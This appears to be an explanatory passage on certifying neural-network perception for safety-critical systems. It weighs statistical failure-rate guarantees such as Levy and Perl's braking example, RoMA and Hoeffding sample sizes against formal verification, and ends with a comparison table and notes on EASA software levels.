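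Levy and Perl describe how an emergency braking system could pass with δ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure they take from aviation. They divide this budget among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. Glare might be present 5 per cent of the time, with a permitted failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and scratches 0.1 per cent of the time, with a rate of 10⁻⁷. Noise would always be present, with a rate of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The weighted rates add up to 10⁻⁹. The example contains no measurements, and Levy and Perl say a full validation would need a real deployed system.

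The number of images required suggests that no such validation could succeed at this level. Hoeffding's formula, which AutoSpec also uses for its learned rules, requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. If the test produces no failures, a simpler calculation reduces the number to 4.6 billion, but the images would have to be independent and represent real driving. Both figures concern failures per image, while the target is per hour, and a camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour.

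RoMA only seems to avoid the problem for single images, because it reads small probabilities off a part of the fitted curve that its samples barely test. Suppose the confidence in a wrong label averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure means reaching 0.5. Under a normal distribution, a value that high, six standard deviations above the average, occurs about once in a billion cases. But a thousand samples will rarely include a value more than four standard deviations out. They can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they provide almost no evidence about the far end, where the failures are. An error of up to 1 per cent, if this means percentage points, could also be ten million times larger than that failure rate.

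Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the values are not normally distributed, and that a badly chosen ε could miss the real hazards. They also exclude deliberate attacks. The method's first step keeps only images that the network already labels correctly, so a detector that overlooks one pedestrian in twenty in clear conditions could still get an excellent score. The authority would therefore need a separate limit on ordinary errors.

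The objection that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons is partly out of date. By 2026 verifiers had settled queries about the far larger VGG-16, at least for limited pixel changes. The objection that a verifier needs the network's weights is correct.

| | Formal proof | Statistical limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it states | No input in the stated range breaks the specification | Failures are rarer than δ for inputs like those in the sample |
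| Rare failures | Excluded within the range | Possibly missed |
| Deliberate attacks | Covered within the range | Not covered |
| Access to the weights | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Main weakness | The range may leave out what happens in use | The sample may not resemble what happens in use |

The failure rate that the authority will tolerate determines whether tests or a proof are more useful. If one failure in a thousand is acceptable, a few thousand independent tests without a failure are enough, and a developer may have little reason to attempt a proof. Testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate a rate of one in a billion for any software, so aviation rules apply that figure to functions of the aircraft and rely on a strict development process for the software. A proof would therefore add most for neural networks at levels A and B, where EASA does not yet accept such networks.
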